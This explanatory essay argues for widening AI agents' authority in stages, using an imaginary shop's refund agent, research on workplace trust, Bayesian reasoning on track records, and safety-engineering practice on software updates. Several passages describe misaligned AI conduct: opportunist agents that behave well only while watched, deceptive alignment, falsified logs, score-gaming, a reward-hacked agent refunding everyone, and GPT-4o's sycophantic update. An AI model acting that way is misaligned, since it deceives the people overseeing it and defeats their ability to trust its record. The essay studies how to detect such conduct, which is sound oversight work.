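# Probation, track records and promotion as a way to widen the authority of AI agents

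## How organizations widen authority, and the proposal to do the same with AI

Most organizations give a new employee limited authority and widen it in steps. During probation, the first weeks or months, a supervisor checks the work more closely than later and the employer can dismiss the person more easily. At the end of it, somebody decides whether to confirm the appointment. Each later promotion adds decisions the person may make alone. A loan officer approves small loans before large ones, and a junior doctor works under a senior one before running a clinic. The people who decide on confirmation and promotion rely on a track record, the stored evidence of how well or badly the person handled earlier cases.

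In 2025 and 2026, engineers, security agencies and AI companies began to propose the same treatment for AI systems that act on an organization's behalf. Under this approach, usually called "earned autonomy", an AI system starts with few permissions, and the organization grants more as evidence about its conduct builds up, provided that evidence stays good. Whether this works depends on how far the reasons probation is useful with people also apply to software.

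### AI agents, and a shop that uses one

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts: a language model that interprets the situation and picks actions, plus external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows.

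A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. An update produces a new version. An instance is one running copy of a model version. Many instances can run at once, and each usually starts without memory of earlier work. The setup is everything around the model that shapes its behavior: instructions, tools, memory, permissions and software. Two companies can rent the same model version and get quite different behavior from it because their setups differ.

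An imaginary online shop lets an AI agent handle refund requests. The refund agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, compares it with the shop's policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to a member of staff. It may grant refunds of up to $50 without asking. The shop is considering raising the limit to $500 and, after that, letting the agent close the accounts of customers who abuse the returns policy. A $500 refund is the same kind of decision as a $50 one, but the shop can lose ten times as much on each mistake. Closing an account requires a judgment about a person, and a customer whose account the shop wrongly closes may not come back. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) gives engineers similar advice, describing a refund agent that works alone below $50 at first, then below $100, then below $200.

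### What an agent can do and what it may do

Capability is what an AI system is able to do. Authority is what an agent may do without asking, including its spending limits, its access rights and the decisions it may make alone. The refund agent can order a $5,000 refund on its first day if the payment system accepts the request, and raising its limit from $50 to $500 increases its authority without making it more capable. The principal is the person or organization that grants the authority and bears the consequences.

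People easily confuse capability with authority because news about AI is mostly about capability. A new model version that does better on reasoning tests is more capable, but that doesn't mean the shop should raise the agent's refund limit. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, also distinguishes the permission an agent holds from the authority that current evidence justifies. An agent that trades shares may have passed its evaluation under assumptions about normal volatility and liquidity. If the market then breaks down, the agent and its credentials are unchanged, but the evidence no longer justifies letting it trade alone. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, separates authority from autonomy, meaning how independently the agent carries out its decisions in practice. If the shop's staff approve every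 recommended $300 refund without reading it, the agent is already deciding those refunds, whatever its official limit.

Probation exists because an organization cannot know in advance how a newcomer will behave. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another whose interests may differ and who knows things the first does not. In *A Sorting Model of Labor Contracts*, Weiss and Wang study a labor market in which workers know their own productivity and firms can learn it only by testing them. In their model, the need to sort workers is enough to produce high turnover among new hires and pay that rises steeply with years of service. They also find that if hiring costs nothing and only the testing firm learns from the test, the firm dismisses everyone who fails. An organization that can replace one AI agent with another in an afternoon is closer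 to that case than most employers are, so it can apply a strict standard.

An employee usually knows whether he is careful or idle, but an AI agent may not know this about itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants for its Claude models, says Claude may be less sure than a human whether its reports about itself match what happens inside it. The shop may therefore get a wrong answer from an agent that is not lying. The developer has some of the information the shop lacks, such as internal test results, but nobody has the rest.

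In other respects the principal sees more than an employer does. The shop can log every action, run the same complaint through the agent a hundred times, and with some systems read the model's written reasoning. But Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero caution in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that this reasoning does not always match the model's internal state. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the principal has traces of the agent but no direct view of its condition.

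The problem can also arise without a scheming agent. Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They attribute much of the trouble to objectives that designers stated badly and to agents that exploit the loopholes. For example, a refund agent rewarded for satisfied customers could learn to give a refund to everyone who complains.

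### Selecting, motivating and training

Probation and promotion of human staff show the employer who is good, reward good conduct, and give people time to improve. Anyone who copies the procedure for AI should ask which of these purposes it still serves.

Firms select people partly by watching them work. Gibbons and Waldman, in *A Theory of Wage and Promotion Dynamics in Internal Labor Markets*, explain pay and promotion inside firms with a model that combines how firms assign people to jobs, what they learn about them, and the skills people gain at work. But some selection happens before anyone starts. Loh (1994), in *Employment Probation as a Sorting Mechanism*, used a 1982 survey of employers and found that workers who accepted jobs with probation tended to be more efficient and less likely to quit than workers who took jobs without it. Loh's explanation is that people who doubt they would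 last do not apply.

This second filter disappears with AI, since an agent does not choose whether to apply. Vendors might provide a weak substitute, because a company that expects its product to fail a trial has a reason to avoid customers who insist on one. Watching carries over well and in some ways improves, since a refund agent can handle more cases in a week than a clerk does in a year, and the log can keep all of them.

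Motivation is harder to reproduce in AI agents. Employees behave well on probation partly because they want to stay, and afterwards because promotion brings money and standing. Shajari holds that AI agents do not inherently respond to career or reputational incentives and do not face penalties as people do, so handing work to software removes part of what made delegation tolerable. Tomašev and colleagues are more hopeful, because they expect reputation to become an asset that gives agents an economic reason to be reliable. They describe "graduated authority", under which agents with little trust work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention.

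Separating the vendor's incentives from the agent's resolves much of this disagreement. A company that rents out refund agents loses customers when the agents misbehave, so it will spend money to improve them. The instance that handles a complaint isn't paid and usually remembers nothing of it the next day. The reward for a good record therefore influences the vendor over months, but it is much less clear that it influences the agent while the agent is deciding a case.

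A clerk who has handled a thousand refunds is usually better at it than on the first day. A model version's weights don't change while it works, so handling a thousand refunds doesn't make the model itself more skilled. The agent can still improve when staff rewrite its instructions, its memory file fills with notes, or the developer trains the next version on the logs. Shajari also points to systems that revise their own prompts, skills and memory in use. Improvement strengthens the case for promoting an agent, as it does for an employee, but the improved agent is no longer quite the system that produced the record.

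The people around the agent also learn, and this part of the training still fully applies when the agent is an AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners justify a gradual start by saying that it limits the risk until operators and users understand where the agent falls short. This reason applies even if the agent doesn't learn or want anything.

### The argument from less critical contexts

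Some writers expect AI to earn its authority in stages anyway, because that is how organizations adopt technology. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are responding to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes the goal literally, gains control of the world's resources and turns them into paperclips. They question how such a system would get so much power. Long before anyone gave it consequential decisions, they argue, it would have to perform reliably where less was at stake, and a system that reads commands too literally or lacks common sense would fail there. In their example, a robot is sent to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its owners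 shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the path to adoption "inherently requires demonstrating appropriate behavior in increasingly consequential situations".

The rest of the essay supports the proposal. Self-driving cars improved in a loop in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. For safety, they would limit the power that AI systems gain from their capabilities, rather than the capabilities themselves. They recommend audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the security rule that a system gets only the access its task needs. Their later *A guide to understanding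 AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the system, so a better technical design cannot remove them.

The argument is only partly right about what organizations do. One of the essay's own cases is a sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain why cautious fields adopt AI slowly, but it also shows that hospitals gave a system real work based on validation results that did not hold up in practice.

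Practice with agents looks looser still. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that organizations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, and they give the example of a procurement agent whose owner reviews its access only at deployment. The blogger shyanming, in *Earned, Not Configured*, complains that companies put new hires through probation, while somebody under deadline writes an agent's permissions into a configuration file. According to a June 2026 Internet-Draft posted with the IETF, which develops internet standards, an agent with 200 successful sessions holds the same credential as one that started today. Adoption therefore doesn't "inherently" depend on the early stages. Organizations go through them when a regulator, an insurer or their own rules require it.

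The argument also covers some failures better than others. An agent that reads instructions too literally will do so whether $50 or $500 is at stake. But a fault that appears only when the stakes are high, or when nobody is checking, can pass every early stage. The extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that developers can test for. They concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively.

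### Earned autonomy as current advice

By 2026 the proposal had appeared in official guidance. The five countries' agencies recommend deploying agents in phases with increasing access, and evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to roll it back. But in the same document they tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and warn that governance mechanisms built for humans do not always work for AI agents.

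Developers have taken up the idea too. Anthropic lists among its commitments to Claude that it will "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". It expects this trust to rest on direct checks of a system's intentions and abilities, on its track record, or on both. Direct checks are an important difference from employment, because employers cannot look inside a job applicant's mind.

In business, the comparison with staff is often literal. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, describe managers who treat an agent as an intern, inspect its work closely and widen its responsibilities gradually. Such managers should be careful what they call the agent. Ferrazzi and Smith cite a finding by Emma Wiles of Boston University that people caught 18% fewer errors in work attributed to an "AI employee" than in work attributed to a chatbot.

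The main doubts concern what happens after the shop raises the refund agent's limit to $500. By then the agent may be a new model version in a changed setup, running as hundreds of instances that can all repeat one mistake. The larger refunds may also attract fraudsters who never bothered with $50. And an agent that behaves well only while it benefits from doing so would have the same clean record.

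## Deciding what the record must show: ability, benevolence and integrity

The shop can log thousands of facts about its refund agent, from the time each reply takes to the number of customers who complain twice. Which facts matter depends on what the shop wants to learn. Research on trust between people at work suggests looking for ability, benevolence and integrity, a list that many later researchers have adopted.

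*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, even if it cannot monitor or control the other. While staff check and approve every refund, the shop is hardly trusting the agent, because it has little to lose. The paper also separates trust from the act of taking a risk. A supervisor hands an employee an important account only if her trust in the employee is greater than the risk she sees in doing so. The same amount of trust may therefore be enough for a $50 limit but too little for a $500 one.

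In this model, a party earns trust through ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with technical work but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusting party believes that the other wants to help it, apart from any selfish profit motive. The standard example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. A party has integrity when the trusting party perceives that it adheres to principles the trusting party finds acceptable. Someone who faithfully follows the principle of seeking profit at all costs therefore has integrity only in the eyes of people who accept that principle.

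Ability, benevolence and integrity don't always occur together. Mayer and colleagues imagine a manager who treats others badly but favors one employee, even at the others' expense. The favored employee has reason to trust the manager, but also to wonder when the manager will treat him badly too. A shop would be in the employee's position if its refund agent saved it money by lying to customers.

Predictability is not enough either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees still don't trust him with it. Similarly, a shop may find it useful to forecast exactly when its agent will cheat, but that is not a reason to raise the agent's limit.

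Colquitt, Scott and LePine tested whether ability, benevolence and integrity each matter separately to trust in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, a 2007 meta-analysis of 132 independent samples. After they corrected for measurement error, trust correlated at 0.67 with ability, 0.63 with benevolence and 0.62 with integrity, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The three overlap heavily, since people who rate a colleague highly on one tend to do so on the others. After they controlled for this overlap, ability still had the strongest link with trust (0.39), followed by benevolence (0.26) and integrity (0.15).

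These figures describe what leads people to trust, not whether their trust turns out well, so they do not show that the shop can worry least about integrity. Trust was correlated with taking more risks (0.42) and with better job performance (0.33), but the performance measured was that of the person doing the trusting. An employee who trusts the boss tends to do his own job somewhat better, but we cannot infer anything about the boss from that. Many of the studies also asked the same people about everything at one time, which can inflate correlations and cannot establish causes.

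Integrity correlated with trust at 0.67 when the trusted person was a leader and at only 0.13 when the person was a coworker, though the coworker figure comes from four samples. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that people care more about fairness and promise-keeping when the other party has power over them. If they are right, integrity should count for more in promotion decisions as an agent's authority grows.

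### One success and one honest act

A clerk who untangles a very difficult refund case has almost certainly shown skill, but one who returns a lost wallet while the manager watches has shown very little about honesty. The psychologists Reeder and Brewer explained this difference in 1979 with a model of how people infer character from conduct. People assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly. One success is therefore good evidence of skill, and one failure is weak evidence against it. People also assume that a dishonest person can behave honestly whenever it suits him, but that an honest person does not steal. One honest act therefore proves little, while one theft is strong evidence of dishonesty.

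In *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov argue that people give more weight to great skill and to serious dishonesty because they believe both are rare.

This pattern does not appear in every study. Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, showed 72 students a series of everyday acts by eight fictional neighbors and asked them to rate the neighbor from 0 to 100 after each act. Over ten acts, ratings rose about 19 points for mostly kind neighbors and fell about 22 for mostly cold ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment with 96 students found no asymmetry for competence either. The acts were mild, such as falsely blaming a late bus, and the ratings concerned warmth rather than honesty alone. *You are fair, but I expect you to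 also behave unfairly* gives reasons to expect the reverse for moderate conduct, because people may allow a fair person occasional lapses while expecting an unfair one to be more consistent.

Rarity explains most of this conflict. Small lapses are common among decent people, so a single lapse reveals little about character. The shop can average a brusque reply with the rest of the record, but it should not do the same with a falsified log entry.

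### When the agent has already failed

People also forgive the two kinds of failure differently. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 business students watched a filmed job interview with an accountant. Her former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

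An apology worked better when she was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of cheating. After the cheating accusation, students rated her integrity at 2.7 out of 7 if she apologized and 4.4 if she denied it. After the ignorance accusation, the ratings were 5.3 for an apology and 4.3 for a denial. Kim and his co-authors explain this with Reeder and Brewer's model. A person who admits ignorance can still prove her skill later, but a person who admits cheating has given evidence that later good behavior hardly offsets.

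In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the accountant was guilty or innocent. When the ruling found her guilty of cheating, students who had heard her deny it rated her integrity at 2.7, and those who had heard her confess rated it at 2.6. Lying hardly changed her integrity rating, but it made students less willing to hire her (2.8, against 4.1 if she had confessed). Kim and colleagues conclude that managers may need to reward honesty deliberately rather than rely on instinct.

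Later work supports part of the result. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* (Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade, 2025) used the same kind of interview with 204 Swiss employees, but tested only a failure of competence. An apology again worked better than a denial, and still did after participants received good news about the candidate. According to *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), silence does not help, because it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement.

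All these experiments measure how an audience reacts, and a shop should be wary of reacting to its agent the same way. A language model can write a fluent apology or denial for any error. Since the instance will usually forget any promise it makes, the apology means something only if somebody changes the setup or the model.

How people classify the failure matters much more. The accountant's tax return was the same in every version of the film, and only the alleged reason differed. A vendor whose agent has paid out money improperly will prefer to call it a bug, which is a failure of ability. Because the agent is software, the shop can often check this by running the complaint again with the relevant rule stated plainly. If the agent now follows the rule, ignorance was probably the cause, but if it still breaks the rule and describes the payment misleadingly in the log, ignorance is a poor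 explanation.

### What 1,000 clean cases reveal about an opportunist

Suppose that the refund agent is either trustworthy or an opportunist, meaning an agent that misbehaves when this pays. Before looking at any record, the shop puts the chance of an opportunist at 5%. The agent then handles 1,000 small refunds without misconduct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance. If a trustworthy agent always produces a clean record, and an opportunist produces one with probability L, then:

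chance of an opportunist = (0.05 × L) / (0.05 × L + 0.95)

If opportunists never misbehave on small refunds, L is 1 and the answer is still 5%. The shop has paid for 1,000 reviews without learning anything about the agent's honesty, and even a million clean cases would not change that.

If opportunists misbehave once in 1,000 small cases on average, the chance that one completes 1,000 cases cleanly is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. The formula now gives about 1.9%. The record is the same in both calculations, so the answers differ only because they assume different things about how opportunists behave when little is at stake, and the record cannot be used to tell which assumption is right.

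The same arithmetic reproduces Reeder and Brewer's asymmetry. Suppose a trustworthy agent appears to commit misconduct once in 10,000 cases, through honest error, and an opportunist does so once in 1,000. If the chance that an agent is an opportunist starts at 5%, one clean case lowers it to 4.996%, while one apparent offense raises it to about 34%, because an opportunist is ten times as likely to produce one.

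For judging skill, a success on a hard case is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose the shop thinks the agent is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and gives it a case that skilled agents solve 80% of the time and unskilled ones 5%. A success raises the chance that the agent is skilled from 50% to 94%. A failure lowers it from 50% to 17%, a smaller shift in the odds.

A record therefore helps to distinguish the two types only if it includes cases in which they would act differently. Routine $50 refunds separate competent agents from incompetent ones fairly well, but they may not separate honest agents from patient ones at all. Close supervision makes this worse. Mayer and colleagues point out that under a strong control system, observers may read good conduct as a response to the controls rather than as a sign of trustworthiness. In the calculation, tight control pushes L towards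 1. Probation consists largely of close supervision, so it protects the shop during the trial but reduces what the shop can learn about integrity. To learn more, the shop needs some cases in which the agent could gain from misconduct and sees no sign that anybody is watching. It can stage these with fake customers and no real money.

### Whether an AI agent can have integrity

Some people would object that benevolence and integrity do not apply to software. The original model lends this objection some support, because it defines trust as applying only to a party that people perceive as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because no other party is involved. Anyone who regards an AI agent as a machine can treat it like the rain. The shop would then need to know only the agent's failure rate, as it would for a payment terminal.

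Others treat benevolence and integrity as dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a manufacturer can test this by dropping similar glasses. In this sense, an agent has integrity if it keeps to rules the shop accepts even when it would gain by breaking them and would probably go unnoticed. The shop can test for that without deciding whether the agent wants anything. Anthropic makes a similar assumption in its stated aim of giving Claude more autonomy based partly on direct checks of its intentions.

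The second view suits the shop's problem better. Unlike a payment terminal, an opportunist fails more often when failure would be profitable, and an average over small refunds hides this pattern. Defenders of the first view can reply that the shop should keep separate failure rates for watched and unwatched cases and for small and large sums. That is good advice, but comparing those rates is a way of measuring integrity.

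The skeptics are right that people are too quick to infer lasting character from a single act, because they assume that character is fairly stable. But a model version may follow a rule under one wording of its instructions and break it under another. The shop should therefore record both the conduct and the conditions of each observation, including the instructions in force.

Benevolence is the hardest of the three to apply to AI agents. In people it involves an attachment to a particular person, who discovers it gradually as the relationship develops. An instance without memory can't develop such a relationship, so its benevolence can only be a tendency to serve the principal's interests where no instruction requires it. The shop also has to ask whose interests the agent serves, because an agent that refunds everybody is kind to customers at the shop's expense.

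### Observations worth logging

Most entries in an ordinary log are about ability, and most of those are about easy cases. The table lists entries the shop would learn more from, along with some that seem to be stronger evidence than they are.

| What the log contains | Part it bears on | How much it tells the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision on a routine complaint | Ability | Little, since nearly any agent would get it right |
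| Correct decision on a rare or tangled complaint | Ability | A lot, especially if the agent repeats it on variants |
| Referral to staff when the policy does not cover the case | Ability, some integrity | A fair amount, if the agent does not refer everything |
| Report of its own wrong refund before anyone noticed | Integrity | A lot, since silence would have cost it nothing |
| Refusal of an improper shortcut that would have paid, such as closing complaints unread to raise its score | Integrity | A lot, if the agent had no sign of being watched |
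| False entry about what it did | Integrity | Strong evidence against, even if it happens once |
| Unrequested warning that a returns rule is losing the shop money | Benevolence | Some, since training may reward helpful-looking remarks |
| Polite apology after an error | None | Almost nothing |

The agent's setup can weaken any of these signs. If its instructions tell it to report every mistake, a report shows that it follows instructions, which is useful to know but narrower than honesty. The shop learns more by removing that instruction in a test and checking whether the agent still reports its mistakes.

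The evidence should also match the authority on offer. Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" must be followed by "trust them to do what?" The $500 limit mainly increases the potential gain from misconduct, so the shop should look first at the entries on integrity. Before it lets the agent close accounts, it also needs new evidence of ability, because refund decisions require little of the judgment needed to close accounts.

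## Deciding whose record counts: copies, model updates and changed setups

When a clerk asks for more authority, the shop can consult one personnel file, because the person who handled last year's refunds will also handle next year's, with much the same habits and memory. The refund agent's log combines the work of hundreds of instances, perhaps spanning two or three model versions and a dozen revisions of the instructions, all under one product name. Before the shop counts clean cases, it has to decide which of them are evidence about the agent it wants to promote.

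### Five possible holders of a record

| Holder of the record | What carries over | What the choice hides |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Almost nothing, since the record ends when the copy shuts down | That the next copy would probably decide the same way |
| Model version | Cases from every copy, including copies that other companies run | Differences in instructions, tools and filters |
| Version with its setup | Cases from every copy the shop has run in this configuration | Changes in the customers and their complaints |
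| Product name | Everything the agent did under that name | Every update |
| Developer | The general quality of its methods, even for a version with no record yet | Differences between its products |

The best default is to attach the record to the model version together with its setup, because that combination decided the refunds. Read strictly, though, this rule restarts the record whenever somebody edits a line of the instructions, and a shop that edits them weekly would never finish a probation. It is more practical to keep the older entries, note the version and setup on each, and decide how much they should count.

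Vendors will prefer to attach the record to the product name, because a good year then stays on the record through every update. The developer's record is easier to defend, at least as a starting point. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe a similar argument from the nuclear industry in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Assessors treat the systems produced by one development process as samples from a common population, use their failures to estimate how good the process is, and apply that estimate to the next system. Littlewood and his co-authors object that this works only if the systems are alike, which is hard to show for software. A developer's good history is therefore a reason to expect a decent new version, but that version still needs its own probation.

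### What copies add and what they share

A clerk who handles 30 refunds a day needs about four years to handle 30,000. A thousand instances working in parallel can do it in a day. Each copy also starts in the same state, without fatigue from a long shift or lingering anger at a rude customer. In this respect, a record from many copies is a better guide to how the next copy will perform than a clerk's good work in the morning is to his work that afternoon.

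Copies also share their faults. Suppose 100 clerks each independently have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule on gift returns. On average one clerk will get it wrong, and it is practically impossible that all of them will. If 100 copies of one model version run under the same instructions, they have roughly a 1% chance of all misreading the rule together. The shop's average loss is the same, but its worst realistic loss is far larger. The scale is much larger for consumer products. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025.

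If the shop draws complaints at random from the stream it will face later, 30,000 clean cases are equally good evidence whether one copy handled them or a thousand copies with the same weights did. But the usual calculations assume that cases are independent and representative. Fast copies make this assumption easy to violate because they can handle so many cases in a single day, and most of that day's cases may concern the same late delivery or sale. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) handles such evidence by considering every set of prior beliefs that fits what the assessor can justify and adopting the least favorable conclusion. The shop can avoid part of the problem by spreading the probation over several months.

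Memory weakens the case for pooling the records of copies. If the shop gives the instance in each country its own file of notes, the French file may fill with advice about shoes and the German one with warnings about a particular fraud. After a few months, two copies with identical weights may decide the same complaint differently. The shop can freeze the notes during probation, or treat each file as part of the setup and regularly test all the copies on the same complaints. Shajari points out that developers can also train into an agent's weights behavior it first learned through its prompts and tools. He holds that the agent's authority should not survive such a change merely because the agent kept its identity.

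### An update under the same name

The best-documented case of an update that changed a deployed model's conduct is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

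Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead, finishing the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm before OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

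The product kept the name GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and concedes that its release notes contained too little about it. A customer who kept one record for "GPT-4o" would have had no reason to split it at the update. The weekend repair also shows that new instructions can change a model's behavior within hours, without retraining. OpenAI also says that users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

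*Earned Autonomy* describes a smaller case, a scoring system that the game developer Schachter built for his own agents. He reports that one agent wrote noticeably worse emails to publishers after the provider updated its model. Within two weeks, its score fell from the level for sending emails itself to the level for only drafting them. Schachter attributes the drop to a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of old evidence by 5% a day once a score has gone a week without new evidence. But if the agent was writing to publishers regularly, the rejections probably caused most of the drop, since each counts twice as much as an approval. Schachter also added a rule that raises the system's uncertainty as soon as the underlying model changes. This rule is the better protection because it takes effect before the agent has written any bad emails.

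Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. After an update, the old log is still an accurate account of the old version, so it remains valid, but somebody has to show that it applies to the new one. A change in authority can also affect decisions already under way. If an order from Shajari's trading agent is waiting in a queue when new evidence reduces the agent's limit, a system that treats the earlier approval as final will execute the order anyway. Shajari proposes numbering each change of authority and rejecting any action that carries an old number. The shop could use the same check to stop a $400 refund that its agent approved on Friday if the agent's limit has fallen below $400 by Saturday.

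### What safety engineers accept as "proven in use"

Makers of industrial safety equipment face the same problem when a sensor's software or the plant around it changes. The international standard IEC 61508 lets them argue that a component is "proven in use". Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* describes this as a route for items that have a long operating history but were not developed to the standard. For hardware, Cristal Standards (2026) lists conditions that include a documented and stable history, an environment that matches the intended one, and control over the configuration.

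In *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, Ladkin (2013) shows with an invented example how the argument can fail. A supplier's temperature sensors have logged more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure. When a chip goes out of production, the supplier fits a compatible one and leaves the main software untouched. A new customer then installs the sensor in a plant that is extremely hot and humid for a few hours every day. Earlier plants reached such conditions only when something went wrong, and they then shut down, which restarted the software. The new chips report more errors in the heat. The third time four errors arrive at once, the error log overflows and the software crashes. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although its safety level allows one failure in roughly ten years.

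Ladkin gives three conditions that a statistician would set. The new use must present the same distribution of inputs as the old one, the supplier must detect every failure, and the record must be long enough. A component that may fail once in 100,000 hours needs at least 300,000 hours without failure, and the next safety level requires ten times as many. The refund agent would have trouble meeting the first two conditions, because a $500 limit brings in different complaints even if the software stays the same, and customers who receive too much money seldom report it.

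Once the supplier has repaired the log, the old claim does not carry over to the new software version. But if the program has separate parts, the supplier can show that the measuring part is unchanged and make a separate case for the rewritten logging part. Developers of language models can rarely do this, because training usually adjusts weights throughout the network, so no part that judges refunds stays unchanged. The setup around the model is easier to divide; for example, a spending cap in the shop's payment software keeps its own track record however many times the model is updated.

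The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, later narrowed the route for software. Its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) covers such claims only for the two lowest of the four safety levels and requires a description of the previous use. It also warns that hidden internal states can change how software runs even when the outward conditions are the same. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2013) proposed that independent auditors check every year how a company records failures and software changes. A third edition of the standard is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revised annex on proven in use.

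### How much an old version's cases should count

Suppose the refund agent has handled 30,000 cases without a failure. By the formula in the next section, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below about one in 10,000. Then the vendor updates the model. Counting the old cases in full would ignore the update, while discarding them would mean acting as if the shop knew nothing about the new version.

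If the shop counts each old case as one tenth of a case, its 30,000 old cases count as 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. On 100,000 refunds a year, the shop must be prepared for 100 failures instead of 10. Cases from the new version count in full, so it needs 27,000 clean ones to bring the bound back to 0.01%. With frequent updates, the old record soon counts for very little. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and after five discounts of this size the original 30,000 cases would count as less than one.

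Statisticians call this kind of discount a power prior. The weight lies between 0, which discards the old data, and 1, which pools them with the new. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions:

weight = d / (2 × N × D + d)

Here N is the number of old cases, and d is the number of quantities to estimate, which is 1 if the shop wants only the failure rate. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per case, a standard statistical measure of how far the old and new behavior differ. If the old version failed once in 10,000 cases and the new one fails four times in 10,000, D is about 0.00016 and the best weight for 30,000 old cases is about 0.09. A weight of one tenth is therefore about right if the update made the agent fail four times as often. With that difference, the old record is worth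 at most about 3,100 cases, even if it contains a million.

These figures are rough, because the derivation assumes large samples and failures here are very rare. Reznik also shows that a weight twice the ideal reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, so an estimate of D to the nearest power of ten is enough. But the formula optimizes for predictive accuracy, and an organization that worries more about a bad promotion than a slow one should choose a lower weight. The larger problem is that nobody knows D until the new version has worked for a while.

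Littlewood and colleagues start with the assessor's confidence, c, that the new system is no worse than the old. If the old system's chance of failure is known to be p, the new system's expected chance of failure is at worst 1 − (1 − p) × c. If p is 0.01% and c is 99%, the expected failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the assessor would have to be about 99.9% sure that the new system is no worse. This is an extreme worst case because it assumes that a worse version fails every time, which a few tests would rule out.

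Littlewood and colleagues show, however, that reusing beliefs about the old version gives overly optimistic results after clean tests, even when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the old version had a fault affecting half of all refunds. A hundred clean tests would rule that out. If an update had reduced the fault to one refund in 1,000, the same tests would probably miss it, and anyone still relying on the old beliefs would wrongly conclude that the fault was absent.

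### Who can justify the discount

The vendor knows what changed in training but gains if the old record is discounted only lightly, while the shop bears the losses and cannot see the training. Drug regulation offers a way to divide the work. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, describes trials that borrow data from earlier ones. In two diabetes cases, the analyses for children borrowed results from adults. The agency's reviewers noted that the disease progresses differently in children but accepted the adult data because the underlying biology is similar. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* stresses that the company must justify its use of earlier data and show that it will not bias the result. In the same way, a vendor could propose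 and justify a discount, which the shop or its insurer could accept or refuse. They should settle the figure before anyone sees how the new version performs.

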